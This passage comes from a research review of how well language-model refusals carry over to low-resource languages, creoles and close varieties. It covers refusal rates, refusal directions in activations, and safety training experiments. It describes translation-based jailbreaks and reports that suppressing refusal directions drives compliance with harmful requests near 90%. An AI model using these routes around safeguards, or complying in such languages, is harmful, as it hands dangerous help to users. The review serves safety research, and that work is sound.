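| Hindi | Indo-European | Devanagari | 43.8% | 6.1% |
| Marathi | Indo-European | Devanagari | 40.7% | 10.4% |
| Assamese | Indo-European | Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% |
| Gujarati | Indo-European | Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Kannada | Dravidian | Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% |

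To support their claim about distance, Shukla and colleagues compare these rates with refusal rates of 80.7% in German, 83.0% in French and 86.3% in Spanish. Those figures are from a 2025 paper by Derner and Batistič, who used a different set-up. They found a refusal rate of 82.7% in English, while Shukla and colleagues found 39.3%. If two set-ups differ by 43 points in the same language, a gap of similar size between German and Hindi is almost no evidence about the effect of distance. Shukla and colleagues call the comparison "conceptual" and plan a controlled one.

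The study's data give little support to linguistic distance as an explanation. The models refused more often in Hindi than in English. Gujarati belongs to the same large family as English and is closely related to Hindi, yet its rates are nearly identical to those of Kannada, which is related to neither. Llama 3 8B also produced most of the harmful responses in Gujarati and Kannada. Its harmful response rate was above 45% in both, so the other two models must have averaged roughly 10% or less.

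Differences in script and in the amount of data could explain some of the order. Hindi has the most text of the five languages, and Marathi, which has the next-highest refusal rate, uses the same script as Hindi. Assamese fits less well, because it probably has less text than Gujarati, but its harmful response rate is less than half of Gujarati's. Five languages are too few to decide between these explanations.

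Shukla and colleagues also point to the many answers in Indian languages that were neither refusals nor harmful. Some were off topic, such as a description of the Kannada language in reply to a harmful request in Kannada. These answers do not show a loss of safety outside English, because they were just as common in English (56%) as in Gujarati and more common than in Hindi (50%).

### Sorting languages into tiers

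Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, sorted 18 languages into four tiers by amount of training text. The top tier contains English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French, and the bottom tier contains Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese. They translated 385 harmful requests with Google Translate and sent them to three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

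For Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate of plainly translated requests rose from about 8% in the top tier to over 70% in the bottom two. In the bottom tier, the rate was close to 80% for Llama, about 55% for Qwen2.5 7B and 35% for Aya Expanse 8B. Swahili is in the third tier, but its rates were among the highest for two models, at 96% for Qwen and 95% for Aya.

These figures are compliance rates, and they look far worse than Atil and colleagues' because Ifebi and colleagues counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success. For the same Qwen model, Atil and colleagues found harmful answers to 36% of Swahili requests from AdvBench, the English test set that Ifebi and colleagues also drew on. Llama 3.1 8B refused nothing in Yoruba in either *Minionese* or the Nigerian study, but only 11% of its Yoruba answers in the Nigerian study were harmful, because it understood so little. The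 tiers are therefore clear evidence that refusals disappear as text becomes scarce, but much weaker evidence of how much harm follows.

The tiers also provide little evidence about the effect of distance from English. Scottish Gaelic is related to English, uses the Latin alphabet and shares a country with it, yet Llama failed to refuse 98% of the time in Gaelic. Chinese has none of these links to English but is in the safest tier. None of the 18 languages is a close variety of English, nor is any of Atil and colleagues' ten.

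### African languages at a similar distance from English

The African languages in *TukaBench* are all unrelated to English, so their distance from it varies little, while the amount of text in each varies a lot. This is the opposite of the Afrikaans comparison. The table gives averages over nine models for the 100 plainly translated requests. An off-target answer neither refuses nor helps, usually because the model misunderstood the request.

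| Language | Resource level | Harmful response rate | Off-target answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Swahili | Highest of the African languages | 8.6% | 4.7% |
| Amharic | Second | 11.0% | 7.2% |
| Hausa | Second | 13.9% | 8.6% |
| Igbo | Lowest | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| Chichewa | Lowest | 18.0% | 13.7% |
| Yoruba | Lowest | 22.4% | 16.0% |

With distance roughly constant, the harmful response rate more than doubles from Swahili to Yoruba, so the amount of data, or something that goes with it, must have its own effect. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-4.1 judged the answers. In a check on five models, it agreed with native speakers about 80% of the time in Swahili, but only about 60% in Igbo and Yoruba and 57% in Amharic.

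Swahili does much better here than in *Minionese*, mainly because these models are newer and Akinode and colleagues counted off-target answers separately.

Comparing Amharic and Hausa helps test the effect of script. They have similar resource levels, but Amharic uses the Ge'ez script, which models break into many more tokens than the Latin script used for Hausa. Akinode and colleagues found that models gave more off-target answers in Amharic and suggested script as the main reason. However, the table shows no such gap for the plainly translated requests. The gap appears mostly in a separate set of requests about African settings, where the same nine models gave off-target answers about 37% of the time in Amharic and 17% in Hausa. If script were the only cause, the gap should appear in both sets.

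People in Nigeria, where Hausa is a major language, wrote the second set, and translators then adapted it for other countries. Unfamiliar subject matter could therefore have made the Amharic versions harder for the models to interpret. Script may still make this worse, but the comparison cannot show by how much.

*LSR*, the small West African test, also claims that refusals are less common in languages with less text. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. *LSR* ranks Yoruba as having the most text of the four West African languages, but Akinode and colleagues place Hausa above it. The gap in refusals between Yoruba and Hausa is only two requests out of 14.

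A bigger problem is that the English requests were direct, while the West African ones were framed with stories, historical settings or cultural customs. The scoring also detected refusals by searching for English phrases, so it could count a refusal in Yoruba as compliance. The fall from 90% to 35–55% therefore combines the effects of language, framing and scoring.

### How to separate distance from data

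A better study would choose its languages in matched groups. Afrikaans is close to Dutch, Luxembourgish to German and Galician to Portuguese. Each could be compared with a language that has a similar amount of text and the same alphabet but no major relative. Basque would be a good match for Galician if their shares of web text are close enough, since both are languages of Spain and Basque has no known relatives. The study would also compare each close variety with both English and its major relative.

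Researchers could use Serbian to test the effect of script alone, because its speakers write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. Tajik is close to Persian but uses Cyrillic, whereas Belarusian shares a script with its major relative, Russian.

The analysis should also separate the language from the requests and the model. Zhang and colleagues do this with a method from educational testing, which treats models like students and requests like exam questions. The chance that model *j* responds safely to request *i* in language *L* is

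*P*(safe) = σ(α*ᵢ*[(θ*ⱼ* + δ*ⱼL*) − (β*ᵢ* + γ*L* + τ*ᵢL*)]),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In the first bracket, θ is the model's general safety and δ is how much that changes in the language. In the second, β is the difficulty of the request in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole and τ is any further difficulty of that particular request in that language. The factor α measures how sharply the request separates safe models from unsafe ones.

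Researchers could then ask what explains the language difficulty γ:

γ*L* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*D* + *b*₂ log *W* + *b*₃*S*.

Here *D* is the distance to the nearest major language, *W* is the language's share of web text, and *S* is 1 if its script differs from that of its nearest major language and 0 otherwise. A positive *b*₁ means that, for a given amount of text, closeness to a major language protects a language, and a negative *b*₁ means that it makes the language more vulnerable. The analysis would be worth repeating with distance measured separately by vocabulary, grammar and descent, because these measures disagree most for creoles.

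Such an analysis needs many languages, and collecting more answers per language does not make up for having too few. Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million answers but have only nine values of γ, because English is the reference point. That is too few to estimate four coefficients with any confidence. The correlation between distance and amount of data makes this worse. If *D* and log *W* have a correlation of −0.8, the variance of *b*₁ is 1/(1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8, times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, so the study would need nearly three times as many languages to reach the same precision. Choosing matched groups reduces the correlation in advance and takes much less work than adding languages.

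A straight line could also miss a real effect. In the earlier invented example, the harmful response rate was 0.55 in the close variety and 0.10 in both the standard and the distant language. If the three were equally spaced in distance, the best-fitting straight line would be flat (*b*₁ = 0) even though distance had a large effect. To avoid this, researchers could add a *D*² term or measure the harmful response rate only among requests the model understood.

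The study would also need several native speakers in each language. In the Stellenbosch conversations, results from two people working in isiZulu could differ by 50 points. With only one person per language, the study could not separate the effect of the person from that of the language.

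## Measurements inside models: the refusal signal in near and distant languages

Refusal counts show that a model declines fewer requests in Yoruba than in English, but not why. The model may fail to detect that a Yoruba request is harmful, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway. To tell which is happening, researchers examine activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. So far their results conflict. One group found nearly the same refusal signal in every language in which models reliably refuse, while another found that almost none of the English signal is present in four African languages.

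### How researchers find a refusal direction

After each layer of processing, a model holds a long list of numbers for the text it has read (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B). Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. They record the points for some harmful requests and some harmless ones, average each set and subtract:

*v* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

The result is an arrow from the centre of the harmless requests to the centre of the harmful ones. It could reflect anything that differs between the two sets, such as topic or length. Researchers therefore check whether weakening or strengthening the activations along the arrow changes how often the model refuses. If it does, they call the arrow a refusal direction. Ivanova credits Arditi and colleagues with showing in 2024 that a single such direction largely controls refusals, a finding based mainly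 on English.

The simplest comparison between languages is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Another is how well a model separates harmful from harmless requests in each language, usually measured by the silhouette score. For a single request, this is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is its average distance from requests of the same kind and *b* its average distance from the other kind. The average over all requests is near 1 when the two groups are far apart and near 0 when they overlap. Researchers can also test whether a direction computed in one language changes refusals in another.

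These measures can give different results. A model might use the same refusal direction in Haitian Creole as in French, yet place harmful Creole requests only slightly further along it than harmless ones. It would then still answer many of the harmful requests, even though the directions match.

### Fourteen languages and one direction

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful English requests into 13 other languages with Google Translate. They translated the models' answers back into English and used WildGuard, an automated classifier, to identify refusals. The table gives compliance rates for six of the 14 languages.

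| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| French | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| Dutch | 3.0% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| Russian | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

The French rates are within three points of the English ones in all three models, so refusals work well in French, the source of most of Haitian Creole's vocabulary. Two of the models are nearly as safe in Dutch, the major language related to Afrikaans.

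The refusal directions were close to parallel across languages. When the researchers suppressed the English direction, compliance rose sharply in the other languages too. Suppressing directions taken from German, Chinese and Thai had much the same effect, with compliance approaching or exceeding 90%. Strengthening the direction brought compliance in Gemma down to 0% in most languages.

Yoruba was the outlier. Strengthening the English direction lowered Gemma's compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%, and directions computed from Yoruba had little effect in most other languages. The Yoruba directions worked somewhat better in Gemma, the model that refuses most often in Yoruba.

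Wang and colleagues therefore claim that the refusal direction is universal across "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which the model already refuses reliably. The claim can't predict whether a model will refuse in Jamaican Patois, because a language qualifies only if the model refuses in it. Wang and colleagues also computed the directions only from requests that the model was inclined to refuse in each language, so parallel directions show only that refusals resemble each other when they happen, not that models treat all harmful requests alike.

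Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to models separating harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. In Llama, the silhouette score was 0.50 in English, 0.24 in Thai, 0.23 in Chinese and 0.22 in German. But it was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, although Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Yoruba also scored above German in Qwen. A low silhouette score alone therefore does not identify the languages in which a model fails to refuse. To explain the Yoruba scores, Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful requests form a tight cluster that is still badly separated from the harmless ones.

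### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. Ivanova applied the same method to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in one model, Qwen2.5-14B, using Google's translation service to translate the requests. No native speaker of the three languages took part, so the manual check of the translations relied on fluency in Russian and a background in Turkish and Persian. The last column below rates the text and tools available for each language on a standard scale from 0 (least) to 5 (most).

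| Language | Compliance rate | Separation (silhouette score) | Resource rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | 5 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 3 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | 2 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 1 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 1 |

Here separation tracks refusals fairly well. The exception is Tajik, which has a higher compliance rate than Bashkir despite a higher separation score, but the gap between their scores is small. Yoruba's score of 0.085 is far below the 0.288 measured in the smaller Qwen model in the earlier study, so scores from different models can't safely be compared.

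In Belarusian, the model gave harmful answers to about 16% of requests, roughly two-thirds of those it did not refuse. Ivanova did not measure comprehension, so the 92% in Tajik could include many useless answers.

High compliance also makes it hard to test whether a direction works. If a model already complies with 88% of harmful requests, suppressing refusals can add at most 12 points. Ivanova corrects for this ceiling by asking what share of the remaining room the change uses up:

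Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before).

For example, suppressing the Belarusian refusal direction while the model answered in Bashkir raised compliance from 0.879 to 0.895. This increase of 0.016 is about 13% of the 0.121 gap between the original rate and full compliance.

The table shows the effect for every pair. A value near 1 means the direction controls refusals in the target language, and a value near 0 means it has no effect on them.

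| Direction from | Tested in English | In Belarusian | In Bashkir | In Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Suppressing the English refusal direction reduced refusals in every language tested, and suppressing the Belarusian one worked almost as well in English as in Belarusian. But suppressing the Bashkir direction in Bashkir made the model refuse more often (compliance fell from 87.9% to 72.2%), so that direction doesn't represent a tendency to refuse.

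The direction from Tajik raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9% (95% confidence interval about 68% to 76%). Ivanova's conclusion that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably affect refusals in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik. The Tajik direction had no effect in Tajik itself, but compliance there was already so high that it could hardly have risen.

The correction magnifies noise when compliance starts out high. One percentage point of compliance moves Δ by about 0.013 in Belarusian, 0.08 in Bashkir and 0.125 in Tajik. In the worked example, the confidence interval for the compliance rate of 0.895 runs from 0.869 to 0.921, so the true effect could be between about −0.08 and 0.35. That range includes zero, so the Belarusian direction may have no effect in Bashkir.

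Strengthening refusals doesn't run into this ceiling. With the English direction strengthened, compliance in Belarusian fell from 24% to 1%, so the model can refuse in that language but does so too rarely. Compliance remained much higher in Bashkir, where it fell from 88% to 41%, and in Tajik, where it fell from 92% to 43%.

The signal may also appear at different layers in different languages. Ivanova computed the English and Belarusian directions at layer 30. At that layer the Bashkir direction was unrelated to the English one (a cosine of about −0.01), but the two were more similar at layers 35 to 40. The Tajik direction was closest to the English one earlier, at about layers 20 to 25. A study of a single layer could miss a signal present at other layers.

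### Belarusian beside Russian, Tajik beside Persian

Belarusian and Tajik are each closely related to a major language (Russian and Persian, respectively), but only Belarusian shares its relative's script. Tajik and Persian are largely mutually intelligible, although Iranians write Persian in the Arabic script. The model refused about 75% of harmful requests in Belarusian and 8% in Tajik.

The third case, Bashkir, is a Turkic language with many Russian loanwords but no close kinship with Russian, and it has the same alphabet and resource rating as Tajik. If kinship with Persian helped, the model should refuse more often in Tajik than in Bashkir, but it refused slightly less often. Tajik is nearly the same language as Persian, but this seems to have helped the model little because the two are written in different scripts.

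The comparison can't show that script is the cause, because Belarusian also has more text and tools than Tajik (3 against 1 on the resource scale). Training on more Belarusian text would probably make a model refuse more often in Belarusian, whatever alphabet the language used.

Refusals also can't carry over from a larger relative in which the model doesn't refuse. Russian was a good source in the three models Wang and colleagues tabulated, with compliance rates of 3.8% in Llama, 9.6% in Qwen2.5 7B and 2.6% in Gemma. The Qwen figure equals that model's English rate. Wang and colleagues give no exact Russian rate for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen that Ivanova used, but describe that model as safe across languages. Persian was not among their 14 languages, so Tajik's poor result might stem from weak refusals in Persian.

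If the larger Qwen complies with about 5% of harmful requests in Russian, as it does in English, then it fails to refuse about five times as many in Belarusian. If it also understands Belarusian nearly as well as Russian and answers in a similar way, it would give about five times as many harmful answers as in Russian. That would be a serious loss of safety in a language that Ivanova classes as "partially aligned". Whether Belarusian is also more dangerous than Bashkir or Tajik, as the exposure view predicts for close varieties, depends on how well the model understands those two languages.

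Researchers could easily isolate the effect of script by converting the Tajik requests into Arabic script and sending them again. Haitian Creole, which uses the French alphabet but spells words differently from French, falls somewhere between the Belarusian and Tajik cases and allows a similar test. Rewriting the requests in the older French-style spelling would show how much of the French refusal signal the modern spelling hides.

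### How much of the English signal reaches four African languages

Oppong and colleagues come close to the opposite of the universal claim. For Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, they computed an arrow from harmless to harmful requests and measured how much of the English arrow it contained:

retained share = (*v*₁ · *v*₂) / (*v*₁ · *v*₁) × 100%,

where *v*₁ is the English arrow and *v*₂ the arrow in the other language. English scores 100% against itself, an unrelated arrow scores 0%, and an arrow pointing the other way has a negative score. The table gives the results for literal translations.

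| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 27.3% | −7.4% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 5.8% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Amharic | −7.4% | 2.1% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.0% |

All 12 figures except the one for Swahili in Llama are below 10%, and six are negative. Swahili has more text online than the other three languages, but that can't explain why its share is negative in the other two models.

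The method probably exaggerates the difference between languages. The harmful requests were translations of one English set, but the harmless ones came from a different collection for most languages. The harmless Twi sentences, for example, came from a set of parallel English and Twi texts. An arrow between two collections reflects every difference between them, including subject and style, so the Twi and English arrows could diverge even if the model represented harm identically in both languages. Wang and colleagues translated a single set of harmless requests into every language, which is a fairer comparison but may understate the difference, since arrows built from the same topics will share some of their direction for that reason alone.

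All these figures also come from layer 16, but the best match with English can lie at a different layer, as it does for Bashkir and Tajik. The analysis is observational too, as Oppong and colleagues acknowledge. They did not alter the activations to see whether refusals changed.

A control language would help, meaning one with moderate resources in which the models are safe. They argue that none exists for models of this size. But in the 14-language study, Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 9.1% of harmful requests in Polish and 10.0% in Thai. If the method found a large retained share in Polish and almost none in Hausa, the result for Hausa would be much more convincing.

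The researchers also estimated how likely the models were to begin an answer with a standard refusal phrase, which averaged about 1% across all the languages. Hausa retained the least of the English signal but had the highest probability, 3.6% for literal translations, against about 0.2% for each of the others. The retained share therefore does not predict behaviour very well, even within the study. The phrase measure is also flawed, because models often broke down in these languages, repeating themselves or switching to French or Chinese.

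Breakdowns also make it hard to tell whether a model understood a request. Oppong and colleagues cite a Swahili answer from Mistral as a clear case of a model that understood a harmful request but failed to connect it to refusal. Yet in a note beside the example, they write that the model failed to understand the literal version and had only limited understanding of the localised one.

### English and Hindi harm features

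A single arrow between averages may combine several things that a model represents separately. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used a finer tool, the sparse autoencoder, which is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from tens of thousands. Each feature ideally stands for one concept. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B in eight languages, and picked the five features that best predicted a harmful answer for each language and layer.

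They compared the sets in two ways. Overlap is the number of features two sets share divided by the number of distinct features in the two combined. Similarity is how closely the features' directions match, since two features with different labels can have nearly the same effect. At layer 25 of Llama, the features that predict harm in English and in Hindi had almost nothing in common, with an overlap of 0 and a similarity of 0.021.

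This pair is an extreme case. In Qwen's late layers, the Arabic and Russian sets had an average overlap of 0.515, meaning they shared between three and four of the five features, and a similarity of 0.684. Arabic, Indonesian, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese formed a cluster that shared many features, although they belong to five language families and use four scripts.

In the late layers, English overlapped little with any other language, at most 0.033 in Llama, 0.125 in Qwen and 0.042 in Gemma. German, its closest relative in the study, was not noticeably closer to it than the others were. This is mildly discouraging for transfer to close varieties of English, but German vocabulary is much further from English than Nigerian Pidgin vocabulary is, and the models have plenty of German text to learn from separately.

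Five features are a small sample of the 32,768 per layer in Llama's autoencoders, and the sixth- or tenth-best predictor in Hindi could be the best in English. The features also predict harmful answers rather than harmful requests. The last layers of the network prepare output in a particular language, so features tied to a harmful answer in Hindi may partly reflect Hindi itself.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar tested that possibility by switching off the harm features while the models answered in Hindi. The rate of harmful answers fell from 27.2% to 8.2% in Llama, from 50.9% to 19.6% in Qwen and from 10.9% to 7.5% in Gemma. Llama and Qwen also drifted out of Hindi and wrote less fluently, while Gemma mostly kept to Hindi. Some of the apparent safety gain may come from incoherent answers, which the automated judges had instructions to count as safe.

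The drift is some evidence that, at least in Llama and Qwen, refusals depend partly on which language a prompt is in, not only on its words or meaning. In Gemma's late layers, safety and language features were mostly separate. Gemma also had the lowest compliance in Yoruba in the 14-language study, but three models are too few to tell whether the two facts are connected.

In Llama and Gemma, languages shared safety features most in the middle layers, but the features predicted harm best in the late layers. A model may therefore detect harm in a way common to many languages, then use that to form its answer in a way more specific to each language.

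### Recognising harm and acting on it

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found this pattern more directly in one multilingual model, using English and several Indian languages. The input language could be identified almost perfectly from the first layer, but much less reliably by layer 11. At layer 11, the model's direction for harm was nearly the same in English and the Indian languages (cosine about 0.90). The change that accompanied a refusal came mostly in later layers and was almost unrelated to the harm direction (cosine at most 0.10).

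The 0.90 and the 0.021 for English and Hindi in Llama are compatible because they come from different models, different depths and different definitions of harm. The 0.90 was measured in the middle of the network, where the representations of different languages overlap most.

Ifebi and colleagues call a failure upstream if the model represents the harm too weakly to trigger a refusal, and downstream if it represents the harm but does not refuse. The results of Aziz and colleagues point mainly to downstream failures. In most of the 23 languages they tested, the harm signal was higher for a harmful request than for a harmless one more than 85% of the time, where chance is 50%. Removing the signal reduced refusals, so models use it.

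An example with invented numbers shows how a model can still have a harm signal in a language where it fails to refuse. The model scores requests in all languages along the same direction and refuses if the score is above 6. Harmless requests average 0 in every language, while harmful ones average less in languages the model knows less well. Scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 2.

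| | Average score of harmful requests | Refusal rate | Chance that a harmful request outscores a harmless one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major language | 10 | 98% | Over 99% |
| Close variety | 7 | 69% | 99% |
| Distant language | 5 | 31% | 96% |

The direction is identical in all three languages, and the model nearly always distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Yet it refuses less than a third of harmful requests in the distant language, because most of their scores fall below a threshold that suits English. The figures in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* are consistent with this explanation. The arrow from harmless to harmful pointed the same way in English and the Indian languages, but it was 37.4 units long in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages.

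On this reading, the universal and language-bound accounts are both partly right. Languages a model knows reasonably well largely share a refusal direction, but how far a request moves along it depends on the language. The evidence for a shared direction is stronger, because Wang and colleagues changed the activations and saw refusals change in many languages and several models. The evidence that nothing is shared comes from correlations measured one layer at a time or from examining five features at a time.

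Weak scores along the English refusal direction can't fully explain the missing refusals in Tajik and Bashkir, though. If they did, strengthening that direction should have restored refusals as it did in Belarusian, but it restored only about half. A stronger boost might have restored more, but in languages with very little training text the model may also lack a working link between recognising harm and refusing.

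None of these studies measured a creole. The nearest case is Belarusian, where the refusal direction matches the English one and refusals are weaker but easy to restore. Nigerian Pidgin might behave similarly, since the models in Anyanwu and colleagues' study refused in Pidgin nearly as often as in English. Most of the extra harm in Pidgin came from answers that were not refusals, and measuring a refusal direction might not reveal that harm.

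For Haitian Creole, researchers could start by measuring how far harmful requests move along the French refusal direction, at several layers and in both the modern and French-style spellings. If scores were low in the modern spelling but high in the French-style one, the refusal signal would depend on recognisable French words. If scores were low in both, but the model answered harmless Haitian questions well, its refusals would have carried over to Haitian less well than its understanding.

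## Training experiments: whether safety data in one language protects its relatives

Experiments on models' internals suggest that refusals in a close variety may be weak but easy to restore. If so, developers might not need much safety data in the variety itself. Since 2024, researchers have checked this directly by training models on safety examples in some languages and testing them in others. Transfer has ranged from almost none to nearly complete.

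### Small gains in low-resource languages

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) started from a version of Meta's Llama 2 7B without safety training. They machine-translated an English collection of requests and human-rated answers so that each language had the same examples. The high-resource group was English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the low-resource group was Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu. They trained the model on all ten languages with supervised fine-tuning, either alone or followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

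Their harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers, so it is roughly how often the model answers harmfully when it understands the request. The table gives the average for each group, then the share of answers that were relevant. The last row is Meta's own chat version, which had far more training of all kinds.

| Model | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Relevant answers, high-resource | Relevant answers, low-resource |
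|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Human feedback added | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning cut the harmful rate by 20 points in the high-resource languages and by 10 in the low-resource ones. Adding training on human feedback made the results worse in both groups. Shen and colleagues traced this to the reward model, which scores answers during this training. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% in low-resource ones such as Hausa and Igbo, so its rewards there were close to random.

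Multiplying the harmful rate by the share of relevant answers gives roughly the harmful response rate. In the low-resource languages, this estimate is about 20% both before and after supervised fine-tuning. In the high-resource languages, it is 32% for Meta's chat version and 26% for the model with no safety training. The chat version refused more often, but it also followed instructions nearly three times as often.

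Shen and colleagues also tried training on safety data in one language at a time. High-resource data helped only the high-resource languages, and low-resource data helped neither group. They conclude that the obstacle is too little low-resource text in pretraining, the first stage of a model's development. To test this, they repeated the supervised fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on translations. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both groups, which left the gap between them at 13.2 points. This only weakly supports their explanation, since more low-resource text should have narrowed the gap.

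None of the ten languages is a creole or a close variety of another, so the experiment can't show what French safety data would do for Haitian Creole, which has about as much text as Igbo but a vocabulary close to that of French.

### English training that reached 17 languages

A few months later, *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) reported much better transfer for a different behaviour. The researchers tested how models continued the openings of toxic passages. They trained the models on 24,576 English openings, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the non-toxic continuation more probable relative to the toxic one.

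The test used about 1,000 openings in each of 17 languages. The models wrote 25 short continuations of each opening, and the figures below are the share of openings that produced at least one toxic continuation.

| Model | Before | After English training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
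| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The continuations also became less fluent in every model, by an automatic measure.

Li and colleagues examined mGPT's neurons to see why safety training in English also reduced toxicity in other languages. Of the model's 196,608 neurons, they found 36 that promote toxic words. These neurons respond to toxic openings in many languages, and each promotes words with related meanings in several languages at once. English training made these neurons less active. Reducing their activity by hand cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1.

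### Matching sentences as a forecast

Transfer in mGPT was uneven. Toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages, including French and Dutch, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Li and colleagues could predict much of this variation from how well the model matches sentences between English and each of the other languages.

They took 200 sentences in both languages and recorded the model's internal representation of each. For every sentence in the other language, they looked for the English sentence with the most similar representation and checked whether it was the translation. The score is the average over the model's *L* layers and the *N* sentences:

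*A* = (1 / *LN*) Σ [1 if the nearest English sentence is the translation, otherwise 0].

The correlation between *A* and the percentage fall in toxicity was 0.73, so the score accounts for about half of the variation between languages (0.73² ≈ 0.53). This correlation can't separate the effect of kinship from the effect of how much text mGPT was trained on in each language, because the four languages with the smallest falls also had the least training text.

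For a creole, researchers could compute the score twice, once against English and once against the lexifier. If a model matches Haitian sentences to French ones much better than to English ones, French safety data should carry over to Haitian better than English data. The test needs only a few hundred translated sentences, and nobody has to judge harmful answers. The older models in *CreoleVal* matched at most 38% of Haitian sentences and 20% of Patois ones to their English translations. Those rates would point to weak transfer from English, although current models should do better.

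Li and colleagues tested no low-resource languages, so the relationship they found might not hold for a creole. A model might also match a creole sentence to its translation only because the two share words, as it easily could with Patois near the English end of the continuum. The set of candidate translations should therefore include wrong ones that share words with the creole sentence.

Studies disagree on whether a model's internal similarities predict transfer better than ordinary measures of relatedness. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) reports that they do, by a wide margin, when models learn a task from examples in the prompt. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026), with 816 transfer tests on 12 African languages, found that they predict it about as well as distance in a language family tree. In *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), a study of hate-speech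 detectors, linguistic similarity was the tested factor most strongly associated with transfer. Transfer was best from Urdu to Hindi, which are very close but use different scripts. This result is more encouraging for Haitian, whose spelling is unfamiliar, than the poor refusals in Tajik.

### Shared safety pathways

In *Who Bridges Safety?* (August 2026), Miao, Qiu and colleagues worked with newer models that already refuse most harmful requests in English. They looked for neurons that matter when a model refuses a harmful request but not when it answers a harmless one. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers that tend to be active together, or where changing one changes the next, and called these links safety pathways. Some of the English pathways also appeared in each of the nine other languages they examined.

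Switching off the shared pathways in Qwen3 8B raised the harmful response rate in the other languages from 32.5% to 91.7% on AdvBench-x, a translated set of harmful requests. Switching off the same number of random pathways had almost no effect.

Miao and colleagues then trained only the neurons on the English pathways, less than 1% of each model, using harmful requests paired with safe answers. One version used English examples alone, and another added translations into the other languages. The table shows average harmful response rates. MultiJail is the test set by Deng and colleagues.

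| Model and test | Before | English only | English and other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench-x | 3.80% | 1.16% | 0.19% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | 12.32% | 3.87% | 2.29% |
| Qwen3 8B, AdvBench-x | 22.79% | 5.88% | 1.82% |
| Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | 15.17% | 23.39% | 8.29% |

In three of the four rows, English-only training produced 73% to 84% of the full improvement. In the last row it appears to have made Qwen less safe, but the starting figure is doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model starts at 28.11% on MultiJail and ends at the same 8.29%. Three partial versions of the method also finished between 23% and 24%, so the lower starting figure would mean that all of them did harm, which would be odd. If 28.11% is the right baseline, English-only training helped a little. But the paper lists different languages for the two tables, so it is unclear which baseline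 is right.

The paper includes a short derivation of when training in one language should help another. Applied to French and Haitian, let *g*F and *g*H be the gradients, the directions in which the shared neurons would have to change to make the model safer in each language. If a developer trains on French examples plus Haitian examples with weight α, a small training step of size η changes the Haitian safety loss (a measure of how far the model is from giving the safe answers) by about

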